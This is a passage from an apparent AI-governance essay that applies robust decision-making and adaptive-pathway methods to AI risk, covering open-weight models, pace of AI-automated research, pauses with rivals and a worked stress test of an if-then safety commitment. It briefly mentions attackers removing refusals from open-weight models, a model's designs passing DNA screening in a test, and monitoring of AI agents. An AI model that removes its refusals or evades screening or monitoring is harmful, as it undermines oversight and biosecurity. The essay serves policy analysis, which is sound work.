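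The argument covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it offers no reassurance about CB-2. It also assumes that the safeguards stay on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed that the company's contractors' conversations ran without biology filters for eleven months. A developer that estimated its risk from the filter's test results would have missed all of those conversations.

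### When anyone can download a similar model

Refusals, filters, vetting and monitoring are reliable only when people use a model through the developer's servers. An attacker can remove the refusals from an open-weight model and run it without filters, vetting or monitoring. Open-weight models were about four months behind the leading models on hacking tasks, and the lag could be shorter or longer in biology.

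Suppose that it is also four months, and that the hosted model has just reached the limit in the first example, an added chance of 0.1 percentage points. With a doubling time of 4 months, the best open-weight model adds half as much, 0.05 points. If the 990 people whom the safeguards stop all turn to the open model, the extra successes each year are

10 × 0.001 + 990 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.505,

which is about 50 times the tolerated number. Making the hosted safeguards ten times better reduces this by less than 1%. Even if only one in ten of the blocked attackers managed to run the open model, it alone would add about 0.05 successes a year, five times what society was supposed to tolerate.

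A safeguard that works only on a hosted model can therefore delay attackers' access to a given ability by at most about the length of the lag, however good the safeguard is. This reduces the 13 months in the first example to roughly four.

This may already have happened at CB-1, because GLM-5.2 had matched Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking by June, and Anthropic protects Opus 4.6 as a CB-1 model. But AISI's hacking tasks did not measure biology, and a model can be good at hacking and poor at biology. Developers of open models could also try to remove dangerous knowledge before release. That safeguard would be part of the weights, though Karnofsky notes that it has its own difficulties.

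Once attackers have a free alternative, a developer can fairly argue that its own model adds little risk. This affects the developer's share of the blame but doesn't reduce the total risk. Clymer and colleagues leave open-weight models out of their safety case, but they show where other protections would enter the calculation. Better public health defences would reduce the damage *D*, and screening DNA orders would lower the chance of success *p* whichever model the attacker used.

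If DNA screening stopped nine in ten attempts that would otherwise succeed, it would provide 13 more months against both hosted and open models. But four months is too short to set up screening, so governments would have to start before the hosted model reaches its limit. Screening also has a tipping point. In Anthropic's test of whether Mythos 5 could design DNA that passes screening, the model's designs passed at least one screening method for 2 of 10 pathogens.

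## When planning changes the arrival date

The calculations for biological safeguards assumed that a model's ability doubles every four months regardless of what anyone does. Flood planners can treat sea level as independent of their plans, but AI capability depends on funding, chip supply, pauses and competition. A government that restricts chip sales may delay a dangerous model, and a developer that announces a breakthrough may bring one forward by persuading investors to fund its competitors. The arrival date is then endogenous, meaning it depends on the planners' own actions and on how rivals respond to them.

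Operations researchers call the general problem decision-dependent uncertainty. Ordinary planners take a list of futures *F*, give each future *f* a probability *p*(*f*), and score an action *a* by its average result:

score(*a*) = sum over *f* in *F* of *p*(*f*) × *V*(*a*, *f*).

When the action affects what can happen, or how likely it is, the list and the probabilities both depend on *a*:

score(*a*) = sum over *f* in *F*(*a*) of *p*(*f* | *a*) × *V*(*a*, *f*).

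Suppose rapid progress across the industry has a 30% chance if a developer keeps a new training method secret and a 60% chance if it publishes. A planner who uses 30% for both choices will make publishing look safer than it is. Leaving out probabilities, as RDM analysts do, doesn't solve this, because a choice can also affect which futures are plausible. For example, a future in which every criminal group has a leading model may be plausible only if somebody publishes the weights.

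### Where the methods assume a fixed future

RDM assumes that plans do not affect X, the uncertainties outside the planners' control. The Colorado team could test every portfolio against the same river flows because building a desalination plant does not change the rainfall. Regret depends on this assumption because it compares plans within the same future. If a pause causes rivals to speed up, the future with faster rivals would not have occurred without the pause, so comparing pausing with not pausing in that future is misleading. Scenario discovery can mislead in a similar way, because it can show that a pause fails when rivals move fast without showing that the pause made them faster.

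DAPP assumes that planners' actions don't affect the variable on the horizontal axis. This holds for the Dutch map, where no action changes the sea level. If planners put AI capability on the axis instead, switching from one action to another could change how fast they move along it. For example, publishing a model's weights to help defenders could bring forward the tipping point of every safeguard that works only on hosted models.

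The planning literature has partial answers. Dewar's shaping actions aim to influence events, though he also saw that a hedge can undo them. RDM analysts can move people's reactions out of X and into R, the simulator, and keep in X only how strongly people react. A "future" is then a type of rival, and analysts can test every plan against the same type and compare the plans by regret again. Robalino and Lempert's climate study did roughly this. Its simulated firms made cleaner technology cheaper by adopting it, so a subsidy influenced the prices that later firms faced.

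Investors face another form of the problem, in which a decision determines when they learn something. An oil company learns how big a field is by drilling. An AI developer learns what its next model can do by training it. Unlike reading the tide gauge at Southend, which does not affect the sea, training also brings the danger closer.

Flood protection can also attract building. Suppose a flood that would cause £1 billion of damage has a 1% chance each year, so the expected loss is £10 million a year. A new wall halves the chance, but people feel safer and build until a flood would cause £2 billion of damage, which brings the expected loss back to £10 million. Planners can respond with building restrictions, as Haasnoot and colleagues proposed for the IJsselmeer. AI safeguards can have a similar side effect. Filters make it possible to sell a stronger model, and the revenue helps pay for the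 next one.

### How much of the research AI does

Endogenous arrival is clearest in the automation of AI research, where a developer uses its newest model to build the next. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced an index of how much of this work the company's own AI performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

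Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. It warned that the industry has no standard way to measure this and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports.

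Anthropic also expects its figures to shift if developers agree to slow down. As a signpost, the index differs from sea level because the company decides how much work to hand over to Claude. If a pause depended on the index, managers could postpone it by asking staff to direct Claude more closely, which would turn AL4 work into AL3 work with little effect on the pace. The index can also change a lot between readings. If Anthropic had checked only twice, the index would have been far past a 10% trigger by August.

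The share of work that AI leads does not measure how fast research progresses. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The slowest remaining step would then limit the pace most. By June, human code review had become the constraint inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

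For most of the year Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace. Its August Risk Report put the speed-up below two, and Mowshowitz notes that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's November estimate was 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's figure was higher than 1.7 because it included unreleased models, so anyone tracking only public models would have seen a slower trend.

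METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI but called that share very uncertain. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, but it is consistent with a rough doubling. If half the work went 12 times as fast and the other half went no faster, the work as a whole would go about 1.8 times as fast.

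Infobae also lists METR's reasons for caution. The test index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A doubled pace could be a one-off gain or the start of a process that feeds itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up even if the developer adds no researchers, chips or other outside inputs. In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if

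return to research × research gain from better AI × capability gain from better algorithms > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given ability) divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to the index. For the product of this gain and the productivity gain per point to reach 1, each point must raise research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated the actual gain at about 9% per point, so the product is 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59.

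At 0.59 the loop is not self-sustaining, but it still amplifies other causes of progress. In the same model, steady growth in staff and chips produces 1 ÷ (1 − 0.59) ≈ 2.4 times as much algorithmic progress as it would without the loop. If the gain per point were 12%, the multiplier would be about 4.5. The loop also amplifies slowdowns, so a government that slows the growth of chip supplies would eventually slow algorithmic progress by more than it would without the loop.

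These numbers could easily be wrong. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues say this implies much faster growth in research effort, but they had no data on how much the extra effort mattered. If research effort had grown ninefold a year instead of threefold, with the same progress, the return would fall to 0.5 and the required gain would rise to 31%. The 9% is an average since coding agents came into use, and Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that it has been rising. In a research note from METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

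Several things could stop an acceleration once it started. Researchers could run short of data or of chips for experiments. AI might also improve only part of the process. Suppose two steps of training each use half the computing power, and AI reduces one step's share to almost nothing. The total falls by about half, and improving that step further saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones. A developer's models might improve very quickly at coding, where computers can check the answers, but much more slowly at helping with laboratory work. The cyber and biological plans would then need different timetables.

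*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares AI self-improvement to an epidemic. Its reproduction number is above 1 when each generation of AI amplifies the gains of the last faster than further progress becomes difficult. In this model, the switch to self-amplifying growth need not happen at any particular level of capability, and a more productive team can move faster without causing it. If so, capability tests are a poor way to detect the switch, and planners would instead have to track how much each generation speeds up the next and how long each cycle takes.

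### When each doubling takes less time

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months. Suppose each further doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. The next two would take 3.2 and 2.56 months, or about 5.8 months in total, instead of the 8 months they would take at a constant rate.

| Further doublings | Months if each takes 4 | Months if each takes 20% less than the last |
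|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 8 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 12 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 20 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 40 | 14.3 |

If this continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 16 months. Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that such growth is possible only if the time each round of the loop takes rapidly approaches zero. That seems unlikely, because a developer has to train and test a model before it can help build the next. If a doubling could never take less than a month, the times would stop shrinking after the sixth. Ability would then double every month, still four times as fast as at the start.

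A government could miss its deadline long before that. Suppose it sets a trigger two doublings before the danger and needs seven months to respond. If each doubling takes four months, it has a month to spare, but if the doublings shorten, it could be more than a month late.

AI may also shorten the response by helping to write filters and search for weaknesses in them, so *L* is partly endogenous too. How much it does so depends on the resources developers give to that work. In one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research, according to Mint. Work that needs people, such as human review or passing laws, is harder to speed up. Each week, Anthropic's monitoring flags roughly 100,000 records of its AI agents' activity for further automated review, and about 50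 reach a human.

### Pausing with a rival close behind

Suppose the leading developer is *d* months from a dangerous capability and its closest rival is *G* months behind. If the leader pauses for *P* months and the rival carries on as before, the leader gets there after *d* + *P* months and the rival after *d* + *G*. The first arrival is therefore at

min(*d* + *P*, *d* + *G*) = *d* + min(*P*, *G*).

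If the leading developer is four months ahead, a six-month pause and a two-year pause both delay the first arrival by four months. Anthropic's six-week delay of its next training run could postpone the first arrival by at most six weeks, or two weeks if its closest rival was two weeks behind.

The delay will be shorter if the rival speeds up, for example by hiring the leader's frustrated researchers or by winning the leader's customers and spending the revenue on chips. It could be longer if the rival depends on the leader. A company that advances mainly by copying what the leader releases will have less to copy during a pause, and might stay four months behind. A six-month pause would then delay the first arrival by the full six months. The length of the delay therefore depends on how much of the rival's progress is its own, which can't be determined from the size of the lead alone.

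### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Publishing a forecast can change when the predicted event happens. If a respected group warns that a dangerous model is likely within a year, a government may restrict training and delay the model. Investors may instead read the warning as a sign that the technology works and pay for more chips, which would bring the model forward. OpenAI's aim of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is partly a prediction and partly an instruction to its staff.

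Sometimes no published forecast can be right. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of arriving within a year if nobody intervenes and a 30% chance if the government does, and that the government intervenes whenever the published forecast is above 50%. Any forecast above 50% then makes the true chance 30%, and any other forecast leaves it at 80%.

If the government's response increases gradually with the forecast, a forecast can account for that response and still be correct. Suppose the true chance is 80 − 0.5*x* percent when the forecast is *x* percent. Setting the two equal gives about 53%, which remains correct after everyone has read it. But the forecaster needs to know how the government will react, and that may be harder to predict than the technology.

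Two conditional forecasts avoid the difficulty, because "80% without intervention and 30% with it" can be right whatever the government does. Sarma and colleagues recommend this form partly because officials can't tell from an unconditional probability whether a particular action would change it. But only one of the two conditions ever occurs. If the government intervenes and no dangerous model appears, critics can say that the warning was wrong, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention.

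Publishing measurements of current AI progress can also change the arrival date. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the company's redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a trade-off. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining what drives the speed-up could give others a road map. He also acknowledged a commercial reason for keeping it secret. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered, but publishing the explanation does risk helping rivals.

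### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Developers might still all stop before reaching a danger that threatens each of them. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this problem in experiments about climate change. Players chose how much of their own money to pay into a common fund, and all lost money if the total fell short of a threshold. Cooperation collapsed when the players did not know what the threshold was.

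A small invented game shows why. Ten players pay into a shared fund, and each loses £15 if it falls short of £100. If each is paying £10, a player who keeps back £1 saves £1 but loses £15, so she pays the full £10. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between £50 and £150. Keeping back £1 raises the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which costs her 15 pence on average, so she keeps the pound. It also costs every other player 15 pence on average, so the group loses £1.50 for each £1 she saves.

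If the players knew that the threshold was between £95 and £105, each pound paid would reduce the chance of the loss by ten percentage points. That pound would be worth £1.50 to the player who paid it, so she would pay again. Better knowledge of the threshold can therefore restore cooperation even if some uncertainty remains.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI developers face the same problem and that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of the threshold are uncertain. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, however, players kept cooperating when they were uncertain only about the size of the loss. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because developers do not have to agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. But they do need a rough idea of where the threshold is, and the point at which AI research becomes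 self-sustaining could be a gain of 15% per index point or 31%.

A few developers who watch each other for years may cooperate better than people in a short game. They also have far more money at stake, and they may think that winning the race would make them safer.

### Joint triggers and verification

Developers don't control where the danger begins, but they can agree on a threshold at which all of them will stop. Each then knows when the others will act, which removes much of the reason to delay. The threshold could still come too late, in which case everyone would keep the agreement and stop after the danger had begun. Planners should therefore set it early and expect some developers to object that it interrupts harmless work.

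Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies file their plans. Each filing would specify what the organisation will do in a given scenario, which observation will trigger that action, and what resources it has set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies could post bonds that they would forfeit if the trigger occurred and they didn't act.

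The less reliably inspectors catch violations, the larger the bond must be. If a developer gains $100 million by ignoring a pause for a month, and inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing, the bond must exceed $200 million a month. At 10%, it must exceed $1 billion. Mengesha expects companies to resist precise triggers, which limit managers' freedom. He thinks merely disclosing plans could improve coordination a good deal, though it would not make a developer keep a promise that had become expensive.

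METR's work at Anthropic shows that verification is possible but slow. From internal data, METR concluded that the public August Risk Report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A joint trigger that relied on public reports would have come late. But METR's investigation took 11 weeks, or about two and a half months. If a company with a four-month lead paused while inspectors spent that long checking its rival, and the rival carried on, only a month and a half of the lead would remain.

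Verification must also avoid speeding up the parties it is meant to restrain. Inspectors could tell the other parties whether a developer has crossed the agreed line while keeping the developer's methods confidential. The other parties would then have to trust the inspectors, as the public now has to trust METR. Trusting them is easier if several independent organisations see the same data, and Anthropic has said that it will admit evaluators from more than one organisation.

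### Trying a plan against several rivals

Planners who can't predict how a rival will react can test each plan against several possible reactions. Suppose the leader is 12 months from the capability and its rival is 16 months away. The leader can carry on, pause for six months whatever the rival does, or pause and resume after one month unless the rival has also stopped. The last plan is a joint trigger, and it assumes that inspectors can check whether the rival has stopped within that month. The rival may ignore the pause, work a quarter faster while it lasts, or pause for the same length of time.

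| Leader's plan | Rival ignores the pause | Rival works faster during the pause | Rival pauses too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Month 12, leader first | Month 12, leader first | Month 12, leader first |
| Pause for six months regardless | Month 16, rival first | Month 14.5, rival first | Month 18, leader first |
| Pause, but resume after a month if the rival hasn't paused | Month 13, leader first | Month 13, leader first | Month 18, leader first |

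If only the arrival date matters, an unconditional pause is at least as good as either alternative against every type of rival. A government that needs time to set up DNA screening might prefer it. But if the rival is careless and would publish its weights, who arrives first may matter more than two or three months of delay, and the joint trigger is then the better plan. It gains as much time as the unconditional pause when the rival cooperates, and loses only one month of the lead when it doesn't.

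If the public defences need 17 months, only a pause that the rival joins gives enough time. Nobody knows how likely the rival is to join. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own. A rival could make these statements whether or not it intended to pause.

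A government can improve its chances by shortening its own preparations, even if it doesn't know which kind of rival it faces. If it could have the defences ready in 12 months instead of 17, every plan in the table would leave it enough time.

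## Stress-testing an AI safety framework by computation

Checking three pause plans against three kinds of rival takes nine small calculations. A computer can check a plan against thousands of futures, as the Colorado team did, and a few people have proposed doing this for AI policy. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an RDM analysis of an AI developer's safety framework, but researchers have simulated related problems, and an if-then commitment is simple enough to test by hand on a small scale.

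### Proposals for exploratory modelling

Max Reddel wrote a series of posts, *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, for AI governance researchers who want to use computational tools. He recommends agent-based models, in which simulated developers, regulators and users interact, each following their own rules. The analyst runs the model in tens of thousands of futures, picks out those with bad outcomes, and uses an algorithm to search for better combinations of measures. The algorithm keeps a combination if no other does better on one goal without doing worse on another, and the analyst tests the ones it keeps in a larger set of futures. Reddel calls his sketches of such models very rough.

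Drescher (2026), in *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, knew of many AI scenarios and forecasts but no exploratory modelling of this kind. Drescher wants models detailed enough to help a particular organisation make a particular decision. For example, if China besieged Taiwan, a think tank might have two days to reach the right American officials, so it would need to know them already and have a proposal ready.

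Drescher suggests either a free model that think tanks could adapt or a consultancy that would adapt it for them. Organisations that used the same model would share its mistakes, and AI companies could use it to predict what their critics would do. Signposts may also fail if developers keep their results secret, because outsiders may then see a sign only when it is time to act.

### What researchers have built

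To test a developer's safety framework, a simulation must include a written commitment, a dangerous capability whose arrival date varies between futures, and a safeguard that takes time to build. Existing simulations include some of these, but none includes all three.

The most complete use of RDM on a nearby problem is a Dutch master's thesis, *Modelling a race for autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023). Wilmes simulated thirty years of competition over autonomous weapons between two invented countries, one richer and more advanced and the other with a faster-growing economy. About 40% of 5,000 runs contained an arms race, which Wilmes defined as a rise of more than 50% in either country's defence spending within five years.

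Wilmes then tried several strategies in 1,000 runs each. In one, much like an if-then commitment, both countries would cap the autonomy of their weapons as soon as either passed a set level. These caps did not reduce arms races much, because the countries built more weapons instead of more autonomous ones. The richer country also lost the competition more often. Restricting the weaker country's access to technology worked better for the richer one. A developer's framework could fail in the same way if it limited one measured ability and the company put its effort into another.

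The scenario discovery was less successful. PRIM found that arms races were more likely when both countries reacted quickly to each other and the weaker one started with small forces, but these conditions covered only about a quarter of the races. To explain the rest, Wilmes had to compare average conditions in runs with and without races.

In *Stress-testing university AI governance*, Poudyal (2026) tested written rules without computation, applying 15 scenarios to the public policies of each of five Australian universities. The scenarios came in sets of three, in which an AI first helped a person with a task, then did the task on the person's behalf, and finally acted with little supervision. Poudyal found a complete route to an accountable decision in 16 of the 25 cases where the AI helped, 4 of the 25 where it did the task for the person, and none of the 25 where it had little supervision.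 The universities usually named someone responsible but gave no criteria or process for the decision. This is a good way to find gaps in a text, but one person did all the coding. Because the scenarios have no dates, the exercise also can't show whether a university would have had time to fix its rules.

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) uses computation to choose among policies. For political manipulation, it considers 31 possible measures, which can be combined in 2³¹, or about two billion, ways. A language model rewrote short stories about the harm as though a given combination were in force, and another step scored how much milder the harm seemed. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best candidates so far, searched for combinations that reduced the harm, had low costs and had public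 support. When these goals had equal weight, it chose only a few cheap and popular measures, but it chose many more when harm reduction had the most weight. The scores measure how people would perceive the harm in a story, and the simulation leaves out the time needed to put measures in place.

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) compares rules for how much authority a company should give an AI, simulating each rule under the same conditions. Analysts would need to compare safety frameworks in the same way, but the paper is about a company's ordinary decisions.

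*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to the timing problem. In it, an imaginary developer divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. A regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and stop any stage of development from arriving more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't overtake the developer. The regulator has to set the rules without knowing how productive safety research is.

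In Gan's main scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection. Reducing the danger to an acceptable level takes 5.8 halvings, each lasting 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety, or about 17 months in total. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the allowed delay extends this to 30. Keeping both promises is therefore impossible if safety research is less than about 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 ÷ 30). A workable policy must also leave time for development, so it needs somewhat higher productivity.

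Gan tests robustness by asking whether a guarantee holds at every productivity level the regulator can't rule out. But the scenario's numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, the rival is modelled only as a deadline, and the developer never has to notice a warning sign. The regulator also sets the rules, whereas developers write the if-then commitments now in use.

### An if-then commitment in XLRM form

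Many developers have made such commitments, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a key part of frontier safety frameworks. Amazon, for example, has committed not to publicly deploy a model that meets its framework's thresholds without appropriate protections. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI's framework only 25% for showing in advance that its safeguards would keep risk within a tolerable limit. Simulation could help developers show this.

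The four headings of XLRM fit a commitment of this kind. The L in XLRM stands for the planners' levers, but *L* in the formulas below still means the lead time.

| Heading | In a test of an if-then commitment |
|---|---|
| Uncertainties (X) | How fast the dangerous ability grows, how long the safeguard takes to build |
| Levers (L) | How early the alert fires, how much of the safeguard the developer builds beforehand, whether it pauses |
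| Relationships (R) | A rule that compares the warning with the time the response needs |
| Measures (M) | Whether the safeguard is ready in time, how late it is, what it costs |

For M, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) usefully suggests measuring the burden on the developer by how many months later it reaches each level of capability than it would on a reference path.

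Suppose that a developer promises to install a safeguard when a test shows that its models are two capability doublings short of the danger. Reporting the result takes one month, and work on the safeguard starts then. If each doubling takes *d* months and the safeguard takes *L* months to build, the promise fails when

2*d* < *L* + 1.

This is the lead-time condition from the flood plans, with warning measured in doublings. Let *d* be 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8 months, and let *L* be 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 or 18 months, which gives 36 futures. These numbers are invented, but the range for *d* includes AISI's estimates for hacking ability. The table shows how many months the developer has to spare in each future. A negative number means the safeguard is late.

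| | *d* = 3 | *d* = 4 | *d* = 5 | *d* = 6 | *d* = 7 | *d* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| *L* = 6 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| *L* = 9 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| *L* = 12 | −7 | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| *L* = 15 | −10 | −8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| *L* = 18 | −13 | −11 | −9 | −7 | −5 | −3 |

The policy fails in 18 of the 36 futures, but this 50% means little by itself because a different choice of futures would change it. A revised estimate could move a developer from one part of the table to another. When AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, a developer with a 12-month safeguard would have gone from having three months to spare to being more than three months late.

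### Where the policy fails

This table is small enough to do scenario discovery by eye. Three boxes stand out, scored by density and coverage as in the Colorado study.

| Box | Futures | Failures | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *L* at least 12 | 18 | 15 | 83% | 83% |
| *L* at least 9 and *d* at most 5 | 12 | 11 | 92% | 61% |
| *L* at least 12 and *d* at most 6 | 12 | 12 | 100% | 67% |

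A developer whose safeguard takes a year or more should expect to be late, even without an estimate of the doubling time. The box that starts at nine months scores worse on both measures than the last one, but it matters to a developer whose safeguard takes nine months. That developer is late if the ability doubles every three or four months, and exactly on time if it doubles every five.

No rectangle fits the failures exactly, because their edge in the table is a staircase. A better signpost for the developer is the number of doublings that fit into its response time, (*L* + 1) ÷ *d*. The promise fails if this number is more than two. An analyst who looked for separate limits on *d* and *L* would miss this single signpost, which may be one reason why boxes sometimes fit as badly as the one Wilmes found.

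### Two ways to revise it

The developer could move the alert so that it fires three doublings before the danger. The policy then fails when 3*d* < *L* + 1, which happens in 10 futures. The developer could instead keep the alert where it is and build part of the safeguard beforehand, halving the remaining lead time. The policy then fails when 2*d* < *L*/2 + 1, which happens in 5 futures.

| Policy | Futures in which it fails | Months late in the worst future |
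|---|---|---|
| Alert two doublings ahead | 18 | 13 |
| Alert three doublings ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Alert two doublings ahead, half the lead time removed | 5 | 4 |
| Both revisions | 1 | 1 |

Moving the alert adds *d* months of warning, while building early halves the lead time and so saves *L*/2 months. Because the values are whole months, the original policy fails only when *L* is at least 2*d*. In those futures *L*/2 is at least *d*, so building early is at least as good as moving the alert.

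This also answers part of Mogensen and Thorstad's objection that counting futures reintroduces probabilities. The earlier alert fails in every future in which the half-built safeguard is late, so giving the 36 futures different weights could not reverse the ranking.

Weights do matter once costs come in. Suppose that the safeguard costs $10 million to build and $0.5 million a month to run, and that building half of it costs $5 million. If the developer turns the safeguard on as soon as it is ready, an alert one doubling earlier means running it for an extra three to eight months, which costs $2.75 million on average. Building half the safeguard beforehand means spending $5 million that might be wasted, for example because the danger takes a different form. If *q* is the chance that the developer never needs the safeguard, the expected extra costs are

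earlier alert: 2.75 × (1 − *q*)

early building: 5 × *q*

The costs are equal at *q* ≈ 35%. Below that, building early is both cheaper and safer. Above it, building early costs more but still fails in fewer futures, so the developer has to decide whether the added safety is worth the money.

These calculations leave out the burden on other people. Legitimate biologists would face filters for longer if the alert came earlier, and a test that triggers further from the danger will usually flag more harmless models. A safeguard built early inconveniences nobody until the developer switches it on, but it may be out of date by then, because engineers designed it before they knew how the dangerous model would behave.

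Spending half of a safeguard's budget early doesn't necessarily halve its lead time. If the safeguard needs six months of engineering followed by six months of testing against the new model, doing the engineering early does halve it. If testing takes ten of the twelve months, doing the engineering early saves only two.

Gan's model gives some support to early safety work. Under a policy Gan calls learn-then-replay, the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path later than planned. Computing power quadruples every year in the scenario, so a developer that starts a year late needs an eighth of its computing power to follow that path instead of half, and can use the rest for safety. In the version that stays within the risk cap at the lowest workable productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

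Under this policy, customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all of the value from the first two. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes in the central case, the version of the policy with the smallest loss needs only 7.5 months of learning and loses 4.1% of the five-year value. A company might find even that hard to accept if its rivals kept selling.

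*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) similarly recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation in the short term but build up the capacity to act. In the example, this corresponds to shortening *L* without moving the alert.

### What the example leaves out

In all 36 futures, the alert is accurate, the developer acts on it, and the danger arrives at the calculated time. An analyst can relax each of these assumptions by changing the rule and counting the failures again.

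| Change | Alert two doublings ahead | Alert three doublings ahead | Half the lead time removed | Both revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Reporting takes 3 months instead of 1 | 22 | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Developer starts work 3 months late | 24 | 15 | 12 | 4 |
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before | 24 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Alert fires one doubling late | 29 | 18 | 20 | 5 |

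Slow reporting is realistic. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a threshold for automated AI research of progress at five times the baseline rate, measured between models at least three months apart. The three-month gap helps avoid mistaking a burst of releases for an acceleration, but it uses up much of the warning time in the futures with short doubling times.

False alarms don't count as failures by this measure, so an analyst would have to add them to the policy's costs. For example, in some futures the danger could still be five doublings away when the alert goes off. If each doubling takes eight months and the safeguard takes three months to put in place, the developer would run the safeguard for 37 months before it was needed. False alarms could also lead to failures later, because managers who have acted on one or two may hesitate at the next alert.

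The row for a late start covers that hesitation and other ways of partly keeping a promise. A fuller model would let the delay depend on what the promise costs the developer. A developer might begin a cheap safeguard on the day of the alert but spend months arguing over one that delays a release, or rewrite the promise first, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. The analyst could then estimate the cost above which the developer stops keeping its promises. The estimate would be a guess at first, but companies have now made enough such decisions to check it.

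Moving the alert earlier helps much less when progress accelerates. If the last doubling before the alert took *d* months, the next three take 0.8*d*, 0.64*d* and about 0.51*d*, so a third doubling of warning adds only about half of *d*. Building early loses less of its benefit, because the months it saves don't depend on how long the doublings take.

The ranking of the two revisions reverses in the last row, where the alert fires one doubling late. The earlier alert still gives two doublings of warning and fails in 18 futures, while the half-built safeguard has only one doubling and fails in 20. The same happens if the ability jumps by a whole doubling soon after the test. The developer should prefer early building if it trusts its tests and is slightly better off with the earlier alert if it doesn't, though doing both protects it against either mistake.

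Rivals limit how much time a developer can gain by pausing. If the developer pauses whenever its safeguard is going to be late, and its closest rival is four months behind and keeps working, a pause gains at most four months. This prevents 8 of the 18 failures, so the policy fails in 10 futures, as many as with the earlier alert. If the rival is only two months behind, the policy fails in 14. If the safeguard's lead time is also halved, a four-month lead over the rival is enough to prevent every failure.

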